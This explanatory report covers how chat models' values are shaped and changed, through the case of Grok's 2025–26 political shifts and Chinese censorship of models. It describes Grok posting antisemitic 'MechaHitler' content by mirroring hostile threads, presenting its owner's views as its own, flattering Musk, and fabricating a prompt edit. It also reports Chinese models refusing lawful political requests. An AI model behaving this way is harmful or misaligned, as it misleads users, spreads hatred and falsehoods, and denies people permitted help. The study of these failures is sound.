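# Deliberately Biased and Persona-Tuned Chat Models: Grok and the Fragility of Trained Values

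## What can be changed in a chat model, and where?

A chat model is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best-known are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Developers decide much about how a model answers, including which opinions it expresses on contested questions, how readily it refuses requests, and what sort of character it seems to have. They can change these decisions after release. Some developers, as well as hobbyists who download and retrain models, have made such changes to suit a political outlook or to give a model a different personality.

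The best documented public case is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence) launched in November 2023 and built into his social network X. Grok's political answers shifted several times during 2025, once overnight after Musk complained. xAI published many of the written instructions it gave the model in those months.

### From text predictor to assistant

A chat model runs on a neural network, a very large calculation whose results depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. The model computes any opinion it gives from the weights and the text it is given at the time, rather than retrieving it from a stored list.

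In pretraining, the developer trains the network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting the weights until it is good at predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which continues documents but is not yet an assistant. It will write the second half of a sermon or a hostile reply in a forum quarrel, depending on the text it is given.

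Prediction of this kind depends on who is talking. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, give the example of a speech by Barack Obama. A network cannot continue the speech well without some internal model of Obama. The researchers call any such simulated character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more narrowly, as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. The speaker's style may be formal at work and casual with friends, but the values must stay consistent.

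Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on example conversations in which an assistant answers well, then has it produce its own answers and rewards the ones people prefer. Both steps change the weights. The first step is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model again later.

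Marks and colleagues describe post-training as selecting and refining one persona, the Assistant, from the many that pretraining made available, rather than building a character from nothing. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it fits well with an older technique. In 2021, Askell and colleagues got assistant-like behaviour through few-shot prompting, placing fourteen example conversations before the user's request without changing the model's weights. If the account is right, the assistant inherits its values from fragments of many people's writing, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* points out that some of those values may be ones its developers never intended.

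### One question, five places to change the answer

On 10 July 2025 an X user asked Grok, "what is currently the biggest threat to western civilisation". Grok named misinformation, drawing on the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* and a list of top risks by the political scientist Ian Bremmer, according to Latin Times' *Musk rails against own idiotic AI chatbot model declaring misinformation biggest threat* (2025). The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Is Already Raging at Grok 4* quotes a post in which Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix in the morning. By the next morning Grok was naming low fertility rates, a theme Musk raises often, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

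eWeek and WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) both retell a *New York Times* investigation, but neither explains what xAI did overnight. xAI could have acted in any of five places.

The deepest place to intervene is the pretraining text. Text heavy with essays on falling birth rates and light on World Economic Forum reports would make the model more likely to write "low fertility". Only the developer can make this change, and it takes weeks or months at best. Outsiders see very little of it because most developers disclose little about their training data. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Musk vowed in June 2025 to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". Even if he followed through, a new pretraining run cannot explain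 a change that happens overnight.

Fine-tuning is far cheaper. xAI could have written a few hundred conversations in which the assistant worries about birth rates, or given a higher reward to answers that express this worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, and it gives a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. A small job can finish in hours or days. The developer can do it, and so can anyone with suitable hardware if the weights are open, meaning that anyone may download them. xAI released the weights of the first Grok in 2024. With a closed model, outsiders can see only that the answers have changed. Even the training examples may not reveal how fine-tuning will change the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only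 on third-person stories about human characters, whose traits then appeared in the assistant.

The system prompt is the easiest place to change a chat model's behaviour. It contains written instructions that the operator, the company running the product, places before every conversation. An edit leaves the weights unchanged and takes effect as soon as the operator installs it. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, made this point in *Fortune*'s *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), after xAI had instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Such an instruction can change Grok's answer about threats to civilisation without mentioning fertility, because Grok's first answer relied on the World Economic Forum and a professional forecaster, and a model instructed to distrust established sources will base its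 answer on others.

There is decent evidence that instructions like these changed Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises a test in which *Times* reporters asked the model the same political questions under different past xAI system prompts, and the answers shifted with the prompt. It also dates one new set of instructions, including a warning against blind trust in mainstream media, to 11 July, the morning of Musk's promised fix. A prompt edit is therefore the most likely explanation for the fertility answer, though the match in dates is circumstantial.

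Operators decide whether to publish their system prompts, and many keep them private. xAI posts Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the record is incomplete. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 is missing from the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand at the time.

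A fourth place to intervene is the material the model looks up. Many chat products search the web and base their answers on what they find, so whoever picks the sources influences the answer. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, launched a search tool in August 2025 that runs on technology from the AI company Perplexity. Its results may be limited to a narrow set of mostly pro-Trump outlets, according to Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025). Perplexity said that Truth Social has full control over the tool's configuration, as reported in Storyboard18's *Donald Trump's Truth Social challenges Google with Perplexity AI partnership*, so the choice of sources lay with the customer rather than the company that supplied the technology. If a tool searches only outlets preoccupied with birth rates, its answer to the civilisation question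 will probably focus on birth rates too, even if nothing about fertility was trained into its weights or written into its instructions. Changing the sources is as quick as editing a setting. Outsiders can see part of the change, since such products usually list the pages they used, but not the pages they were barred from using.

The last place is the network's internal activity while it generates an answer. Researchers can find patterns in that activity that go with a particular trait, then strengthen or weaken them directly. Marks and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Templeton and colleagues located patterns for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, injected them, and got a sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic assistant. Such patterns are called persona vectors, after Anthropic's *Persona vectors*. The method requires access to the weights, so only the developer or people working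 with open models can use it. Once the pattern is found, the adjustment takes effect immediately and is just as easy to reverse. Users can't inspect it, because there is no text to leak. The method is also imprecise for a case like Grok's. Strengthening sycophancy might well make a model agree with its owner, but it would make it agree with every other user too. The accounts of Grok's shifts in 2025 describe edits to instructions and do not mention this technique.

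### What has changed, and did anyone mean it?

People who say that a chatbot "has changed" may be talking about its tone, its stated values or its conduct. Tone is the manner of an answer. Grok could give the same warning about birth rates in the voice of a civil servant or a stand-up comedian. Stated values are the positions and priorities a model expresses when asked. Conduct is what the model does, including which sources it consults, what it refuses, and how much effort it puts into a task whose purpose conflicts with its stated views.

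These can differ within a single reply. In July 2025, Willison asked the newly released Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians (*Grok*, 2025). Its visible reasoning began with a statement that Grok has no personal opinions. Grok then searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". A questionnaire about its values would have recorded the disclaimer or the one-word answer, but not the search.

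That episode was probably an accident. Willison found nothing in the system prompt about consulting Musk. He guessed that the model treated Musk's views as the nearest thing to its own because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. A few days later, xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction that answers should not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The behaviour was also inconsistent. For another user, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

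An accidental slant of this sort differs from a character that a developer declares and from a slant that a developer adds without disclosing it. Grok has had something of both. Musk declared its character when he advertised it as the most "based" chatbot, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* paraphrases as the one least compromised by liberal dogma. But xAI also professes "political neutrality", and a user who believes this has no reason to look on GitHub for the instructions that shape Grok's answers. Intent is also hard to establish from outside, since the same slanted answer could come from a deliberate edit or an oversight.

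### Biased compared with what?

To call a model biased is to say that it tilts relative to something, and arguments about Grok often leave the something out.

When a question has a factual answer, the evidence is the obvious standard for judging a model's reply. Researchers can count deaths from political violence in the United States, and The Decoder notes that several studies support Grok's earlier answer that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, which annoyed Musk. On the civilisation question, evidence can show how fast birth rates are falling or how far false stories travel, but ranking the two as threats requires a judgement about what matters most.

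For questions like that, many people would compare the model's answers with the median voter's in a public opinion survey, which requires choosing which public to use. According to eWeek, one reason researchers give for the leftward lean of most chatbots is that the training data reflect a global perspective. A model could be in the middle of world opinion and still look left-wing in Texas.

In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) ask a model a fixed set of questions at two different times and test whether the answers differ by more than chance would produce. This method does not require a definition of the political centre, but it cannot show whether the first answers were already slanted.

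The remaining way to judge Grok's neutrality is to compare it with rival models, but this is unreliable. Musk has shared research that places Grok closer to the centre than its competitors. The Decoder instead treats rivals as a neutral benchmark. It calls the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, without the editorial instructions, "much more neutral" and likens its answers to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Yet eWeek's account of the same investigation mentions studies in which ChatGPT and Gemini lean left. Grok without the instructions is therefore neutral compared with its rivals but may well lean left compared with American voters, so xAI could call its edits a correction. That defence works only for edits that bring answers closer to a standard named in advance, and replacing a concern about misinformation with one the owner favours does not appear to do that.

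A developer who doesn't try to set a model's values still influences them, because post-training rewards some answers over others and somebody has to decide which answers are better. Asked the civilisation question, a model can name one threat, list several, ask what the user cares about, or decline, and the training will favour one of these whether or not anyone thought about politics when designing it. Declining is also a position, as when Grok would not say in May 2025 whether the left or the right had been more violent "without neutral statistics", which implies that the existing statistics are not neutral. Researchers also trace the leftward lean of most chatbots to training that rewards "kind and fair" answers, which developers probably did not see as a partisan choice.

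*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality instead. Some apply to a single answer, others to a whole system or to the range of systems available, and each has drawbacks. A developer that has chosen among them must still get the chosen values into the model. Anthropic, which works on this more openly than most, describes shaping a model's character as "more of an art than a science".

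## What was done to Grok, and what followed?

In December 2023, soon after xAI opened Grok to paying X subscribers, the research scientist David Rozado gave it the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that scores respondents from left to right and from authoritarian to libertarian. Grok scored as left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT. Users were also sharing its progressive answers on climate change, social justice and transgender identity. Musk replied that xAI would take "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

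He named no method. xAI was not yet publishing Grok's system prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company edited the instructions, retrained the model or did very little. A change from August 2024 is better documented, but it had nothing to do with ideology. After Grok gave out false information about ballot deadlines in the presidential election and several state election officials complained, xAI made the chatbot send users with election questions to the government site vote.gov.

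Whatever xAI did about politics in that first year, Grok still criticised the company's owner. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, January 2025) reported that Grok answered no to the title question. Among its reasons were the misinformation Musk had spread and the labour practices at his companies.

### Two edits that xAI disowned

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Within days, users noticed that the chatbot would no longer name Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. A line in its system prompt told it to disregard any source saying that either man did so. Users could read the line because xAI did not hide its prompts. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, said it left them visible on purpose, so that people could see what it was asking Grok to do.

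The evidence of how Grok was changed is unusually good here, since the public has both the text of the instruction and xAI's confirmation. In posts that Fortune (2025) quotes, Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI withdrew the line, which had not worked very well. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* describes a user who briefly got Grok 3 past the restriction, and it swore at both men and accused them of posting wild claims on X. Babuschkin's account does not explain what the employee thought the change would help with, or how one person could alter a public product's instructions unnoticed.

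Three months later xAI offered much the same defence. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. Users had asked about topics such as the renaming of HBO Max, cuts to Medicaid and a baseball player's salary. xAI ignored reporters for more than a day. It then said in a statement, which Platformer reproduces, that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 in the morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

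Two computer scientists had already pointed to the system prompt before xAI confirmed it. They reasoned that someone who wanted to change a bot's output very fast, with no regard for the effect on everything else, would edit the prompt. xAI did not name the person responsible. When the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci asked, Grok produced what it presented as the text of the edit, but a chatbot can easily invent such a text. Nothing on the public record connects Musk to the edit, though the circumstances invited suspicion of him. He often posts about violence against white South Africans, and a month earlier Grok had answered that no trustworthy source supported his claim of a genocide.

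xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and staff a monitoring team around the clock. A few days later Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. When users challenged it, the chatbot attributed the answer to the same unauthorised change and added that xAI had corrected the problem, then went on to state, falsely, that academics dispute the death toll. If xAI really had removed the edit by then, the second falsehood needs another cause, and nobody has established one.

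### Sixteen hours in July

Musk announced the next change in advance. In June 2025 Grok cited Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group that Musk was suing. "Your sourcing is terrible," he publicly told the chatbot, according to Musk Watch, adding that an update was coming that week. On 4 July he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". PolitiFact places the relevant edit to the published instructions on the same holiday weekend.

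The edit added two lines. One instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and added "No need to repeat this to the user". xAI was asking Grok to apply a political assumption without mentioning it to users, although anyone could read the instruction on GitHub. The other line instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Lucas Hansen of CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was more aggressive than the prompt from two months earlier, which had only warned against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media. Users soon saw a difference in Grok's answers. It told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

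Grok's posts got much worse on 8 July. It named Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", blamed Jewish executives for diversity in films, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a villain in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. X deleted many of the posts, and that evening Grok stopped replying in text. Poland's digital minister said he would ask the European Union to investigate, a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok over insults to President Erdoğan, and a plan to give the chatbot to staff at a US federal agency did not go ahead.

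Willison, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, first suspected the two lines from the holiday weekend. Late on Friday 11 July, xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI said the trouble began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July with an update to an "upstream code path", software that prepares the model's input. The update unexpectedly restored instructions that the company had retired. xAI's account did not involve a change to the model's weights. The faulty version ran for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

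xAI's staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and searched for the cause by ablation. In an ablation, an engineer removes one part of a system and checks whether the behaviour goes away. Applied to a prompt, this means deleting a line, running the same X posts through the model again, and comparing the new replies with the old. If the offensive replies stop when one line goes and persist when others do, that line is probably to blame. Lines can also act together, so a careful test removes them in combination as well.

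The company blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third instructed it to reply "just like a human", keep things engaging, and avoid repeating what was in the original post.

None of these lines calls for praise of Hitler. The damage came from how they combined with the threads in which people tagged the bot. Suppose five users are trading antisemitic jokes and a sixth asks Grok to join in. The model receives the jokes along with its general instructions and the three lines. The general instructions favour a responsible answer or a refusal, but the three lines call for a reply that matches the thread's tone, is engaging, and reads like a human's post, and a refusal doesn't fit that description.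 xAI found that the order to follow a user's tone and context caused Grok to prioritise the earlier posts, "including any unsavory posts". The lines also reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought out in the same thread. Grok's own replies presumably made this worse, since each one became part of the conversation that the next reply had to match.

Other posts from that day support the mirroring account. In Polish, Grok used obscenities to attack Prime Minister Donald Tusk, calling him a traitor who had sold the country to Germany, but it also attacked his right-wing rivals, the Law and Justice party. A chatbot that xAI had simply tilted to the right would have been unlikely to attack both. Musk's explanation on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", also supports this account.

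There are still good reasons not to take the post-mortem as the whole story. It gives no test results, so it depends on xAI's own account. The line about offending people never appeared in the prompts that xAI had promised in May to publish. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users, which mirroring alone does not explain. eWeek gives a rogue employee as the official explanation for July, but this conflicts with xAI's statement and seems to confuse July with the earlier episodes.

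The software developer Ian Bicking raised a more basic objection, which Willison added to his post. "It feels very credulous to ascribe what happened to a system prompt update," Bicking wrote, arguing that a small edit could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, the instructions were only a trigger, and xAI's training had left Grok with unusually weak resistance to them. Bicking was not reporting an experiment, but his point is fair, because an ablation can identify which line triggers a behaviour without explaining why the model was so susceptible to it.

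xAI took down the "politically incorrect" line as well after the posts. On 15 July it put the line back, according to The Decoder. That would have been reckless if the company thought the line had caused the scandal, so xAI does seem to have believed its own finding.

### Searching for the owner's opinion

Grok 4 came out on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts, and users soon noticed it looking up Musk's views. Willison's one-word question about Israel was one case, and AFP found others. When AFP asked whether humans should colonise Mars, Grok first read Musk's latest posts on the subject and then gave his opinion as its main answer. Asked about the New York mayoral election, it found no relevant post by Musk but wrote that the candidate Zohran Mamdani's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) also reports that Grok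 did not cite Musk in most of the agency's tests.

The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok searched for Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when a user asked for the best type of mango. The wording of a question also affected what Grok searched for. When asked whom "one" should support, it drew on a range of sources and compared the arguments, but when asked whom "you" support, it searched for an opinion to present as its own.

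TechCrunch thought Grok 4 might have been designed to check Musk's opinions, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*. Willison disagreed because he found no such instruction in the system prompt, which called for sources representing all parties. eWeek states that a July update included an instruction to give extra weight to Musk's posts, but nothing in the prompt that Willison and The Decoder examined matches this, and xAI's later edits went in the opposite direction.

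xAI responded in two steps. By 13 July it had added a comment to the system prompt, explaining that forming preferences from its developers' public statements was not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July it published the explanation and the added instruction covered earlier.

The same statement addressed an odder problem. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found viral jokes about the previous week, and answered "MechaHitler". The answer came from the search results, not from its instructions. xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Willison (2025) records that xAI later extended this rule to cases where users explicitly ask for a search. It is unclear whether xAI ever delivered the promised fix to the model itself.

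### Characters that users choose

In the same month, xAI released companions, animated characters that users can choose and talk to. They include Ani, a sexualised anime girl, and Bad Rudi, a red panda who insults users and tries to recruit them into a gang. xAI toned Bad Rudi down after complaints. xAI again used the system prompt to shape how the characters behave. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website was leaking the prompts for Ani and other personas, including a doctor, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist.

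These are declared personas, so a user who selects Bad Rudi can expect rudeness. The conspiracy theorist is a harder case because its instructions were to convince users that conspiracy theories, such as the existence of a secret global cabal, are true. A user who picks that character has agreed to hear such theories, but not to have the chatbot try to persuade them.

### The *New York Times* replays the old prompts

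The evidence so far that prompts moved Grok's politics consists of dates and anecdotes. In September 2025 the *New York Times* published something closer to an experiment. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, which lets programmers send text to the model directly. They placed one of xAI's historical system prompts in front each time and compared the answers that each prompt produced. eWeek puts the total at thousands of responses, which matters because a chatbot's answer to the same question varies between attempts.

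The method can separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the weights, which ordinary use of Grok does not. If the weights stay the same and only the prompt changes, any consistent difference in the answers comes from the prompt.

Some of Grok's answers changed. Under the prompt of 16 May, it declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the "politically incorrect" prompt of July, it answered that the data associated the left with more violent incidents. On 8 July it described the number of genders as "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it was calling that idea "subjective fluff" and giving the number as two.

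The prompts in force by 11 July had moved more than half the answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder writes only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, but the *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) makes clear that these answers had moved. Of the 41 answers, at least 21 moved right and around 14 moved left, so very few did not change. Describing the study as proof that xAI pushed Grok to the right leaves out the third of answers that moved left. "It's not that easy to control," Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the *Times*.

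On the same questions, the business version of Grok, which runs without the editorial instructions, gave the more neutral answers described earlier. This is the best available evidence that most of the public chatbot's distinctive slant in mid-2025 came from its prompt. If xAI had trained a strong conservative slant into the weights, the business version should have shown it too.

But the study tests only prompts, so it cannot rule out other causes. Replaying the May prompt does not restore the weights Grok had in May. It also leaves out the X threads and search results that surround a public reply. According to xAI, this context caused much of the harm in July.

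### From criticism to flattery

On 20 November 2025, users reported that Grok, which had called Musk a bad person ten months earlier, had begun to praise him lavishly. It rated him fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James, picked him to beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match, and ranked his intellect with Leonardo da Vinci's. People then competed to find the silliest question, and Grok answered that Musk would have run a communist state better than Lenin and risen from the dead faster than Jesus.

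Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated the chatbot, and many of the replies disappeared. His explanation covers the replies to the silly questions that users competed to ask, but not the praise that users reported in answers to unrelated requests. It also doesn't explain why Grok had a bias toward Musk in particular that users could exploit.

Nobody has established what made Grok flatter Musk. xAI had released a new model, Grok 4.1, on 17 November, after two weeks of quietly testing versions on live users and refining the model's behaviour with their feedback. Training on what users like can make a model more flattering in general, but it would not single out Musk unless the model had also kept its July habit of treating his views as its own. A line in the prompt could also have caused the flattery. Both explanations are guesses, and xAI has given the public little information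 to test them.

### Grok 4.20 and the case against its rivals

By early 2026 xAI was openly advertising Grok's slant. "Grok 4.20 is BASED," Musk wrote as the new version reached users, and he posted screenshots comparing it with other chatbots. When asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok answered no, ChatGPT and Claude ultimately answered yes, and Gemini called the matter complex. When asked for a yes or no on whether Trump is racist, Grok again answered no, while the others declined to choose. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and that every other major model had been "lobotomized by the woke mind virus".

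Setting the insults aside, xAI has an argument worth considering. If Grok without its instructions leans left like its rivals, xAI's edits could count as a correction, and the company has said since 2023 that it wants Grok in the political centre. Fox News also cites a Manhattan Institute report from early 2025 that ranked Grok close behind Gemini, apparently as the second least biased model. A chatbot that finds merit on both sides of every dispute will be wrong whenever one side has none, so xAI can also argue that refusing to answer is sometimes evasion.

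The examples Musk chose don't support this very well. Whether America is on stolen land depends on what counts as theft and who inherits the guilt, and "no" is no more neutral than "yes". After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a widely shared comparison asked whether Trump had been right to authorise the strike. Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Claude and Gemini would not give a one-word verdict. In every advertised case, Grok gave the answer Trump's supporters would prefer. Promoters picked these cases, so they are weak evidence of Grok's average answer, but they show what xAI and its supporters count as success. The Manhattan Institute report predates the edits of July 2025, so if it is right, Grok was already near the centre before xAI started its most aggressive corrections.

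In reply, OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show detectable political bias. But most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so a rate calculated over all responses would be tiny even if its political answers were badly biased.

Outsiders cannot tell how xAI produced Grok 4.20's answers. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page still showed that its published prompts were last updated on 18 November 2025, two days before the reports of flattery and months before Grok 4.20. xAI has since released several more versions, up to Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026. It had promised transparency after the "white genocide" replies, but kept that promise for only about six months. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok into its networks, and said that the department's AI systems "will not be woke".

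### Did xAI retrain Grok as well?

Most of the changes with a known cause came from written instructions. There is decent evidence that xAI also tried to train Musk's politics into the weights, but almost none about how far it succeeded.

The best evidence concerns the people who rate Grok's answers during post-training, whom xAI calls tutors. Futurism's *Fire in the Hole* puts their number at about 1,500 and their pay at $35 to $65 an hour. In February 2025, Business Insider obtained internal documents and spoke to seven current and former employees for an investigation that BusinessGhana republished as *Inside Grok's war on woke*. In a training document, xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and described wokeness as "a breeding ground for bias". Sample prompts included "Is it possible to be racist against white people?" xAI also instructed reviewers to challenge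 Grok's answers on feminism and socialism, according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, which draws on the same investigation.

Post-training rewards the answers that raters prefer, so guidance like this can change the model's weights over many thousands of ratings, and later edits to the system prompt would not undo that change. However, CBS News notes that the documents also told tutors Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias. The documents are evidence of what xAI asked for, but they don't establish what the model learned.

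Musk's plans for the training text are even weaker evidence. When he vowed to rewrite the corpus of human knowledge in June 2025, he also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning claims that are politically incorrect but true. Many of the replies were false. PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* lists some, including claims that second-hand smoke is harmless and that Michelle Obama is a man. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used any of the replies or how it would have filtered them.

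Grok's searches for Musk's posts are the clearest sign in the record that its training had given it a political habit. Outsiders found no instruction asking for them, and xAI promised to fix "the underlying model", so by the company's own account the cause lay at least partly in the weights. But the searches are a poor example of deliberate retraining, because the habit probably arose by accident and xAI disowned it within days.

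The business version of Grok, however, gives answers close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If eighteen months of anti-woke training had succeeded, its answers should have differed more. The tutors' work may have been too mild to matter, or it may only have cancelled out a stronger leftward lean that Grok would otherwise have had. Musk acknowledged in 2026 that xAI had partly trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's GPT models, which would have passed on some of ChatGPT's opinions along with its skills. Independent researchers could look for traces of all this in the weights, but xAI has not released those of Grok 3 or Grok 4.

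A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* found misleading claims in about 10% of Grok's replies on climate, a problem he did not see in other major models. The cause could be Grok's training or its instructions, but Grok also draws on posts from X, where climate denial is common. Access to outside sources can also make its answers more accurate. Hvylya's *Musk Tried to Build an Anti-Woke AI* reports second-hand on a study in which Grok's fact-checks on X roughly matched those of professional fact-checkers when it could search for evidence. In that study, Grok labelled posts by Republicans as misinformation more often than posts by Democrats.

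## Which other developers have tuned a model's values or personality?

xAI stands out for how often it changed Grok and how openly its owner complained, but every company that post-trains a chat model decides what the model should value. The cases differ mainly in who wanted the change and whether anyone told the users. In China the state sets political limits and companies build them in. Since 2025 the US government has attached political conditions to the chatbots it buys. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long descriptions of the character they are trying to produce, while Meta announced a political aim for its Llama 4 models in much less detail. OpenAI has also, at least twice, given ChatGPT a habit that nobody there had asked for.

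### China's content rules

China's rules for chatbots and similar services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values". It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.

The government leaves enforcement to companies, as it has long done with social media, and can fine or shut down the ones that do it badly. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a company must pass a security assessment before opening a service to the public, register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), use lawful training data, and prevent illegal content by screening answers and retraining the model. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. CAC teams also audit models to see how often they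 respond acceptably to politically sensitive questions.

Developers can meet these demands through the training data, through software that filters content, or through the model's weights. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the CAC reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and had set strict standards for collecting text from the web. Two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight Technology, improved the software that recognises and blocks sensitive content. When such software runs outside the model, anyone who runs the model without it gets unfiltered answers. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to escape because they are part of every copy of the model. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* summarises a study called R1dacted, which found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was still censored when run on local machines. DeepSeek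 had therefore put at least some of the censorship into the weights.

### What tests of Chinese models find

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

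Pan and Xu found that refusals depended more on where a model was made than on the language of the question. Refusals fell in English, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models refused more only because they had learned from censored Chinese text, language should have mattered more. The gap mostly closed on 30 less sensitive topics, which would be odd if Chinese models were just less capable or more likely to refuse in general. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the four, was a version that predates the rules. But that is only one model, and Pan and Xu say they have not shown that regulation is the cause.

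Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models more precisely in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the place names and the word for the government. A model that is just generally cautious about political requests should treat all three alike.

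The four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 29% of those set in the invented place. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the petition was set in Chinese cities, it declined and recommended official channels. American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. Liu and colleagues don't establish why. Perhaps American safety training makes models less likely to help people do things that could get them arrested.

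They also varied the kind of activity. Chinese models refused 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion and 60% of those that involved organising other people. The increase was just as large when the activity supported the government, from 24% to 54%. Political scientists had already found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerate complaints but remove posts that could bring a crowd together, even in support of the government.

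However, the models distinguish criticism from organising less carefully than the censors do. They refused 42% of requests for plain criticism of a government, with no organising involved. To check whether the models could tell the two apart, Liu and colleagues asked them to label the same requests in Chinese instead of carrying them out. Three of the four models labelled every request, and those three identified the criticism correctly 95% of the time. One likely reason for the extra refusals is that a company risks punishment if its model answers too much, but risks very little if it answers too little. Confused safety training could produce the same result.

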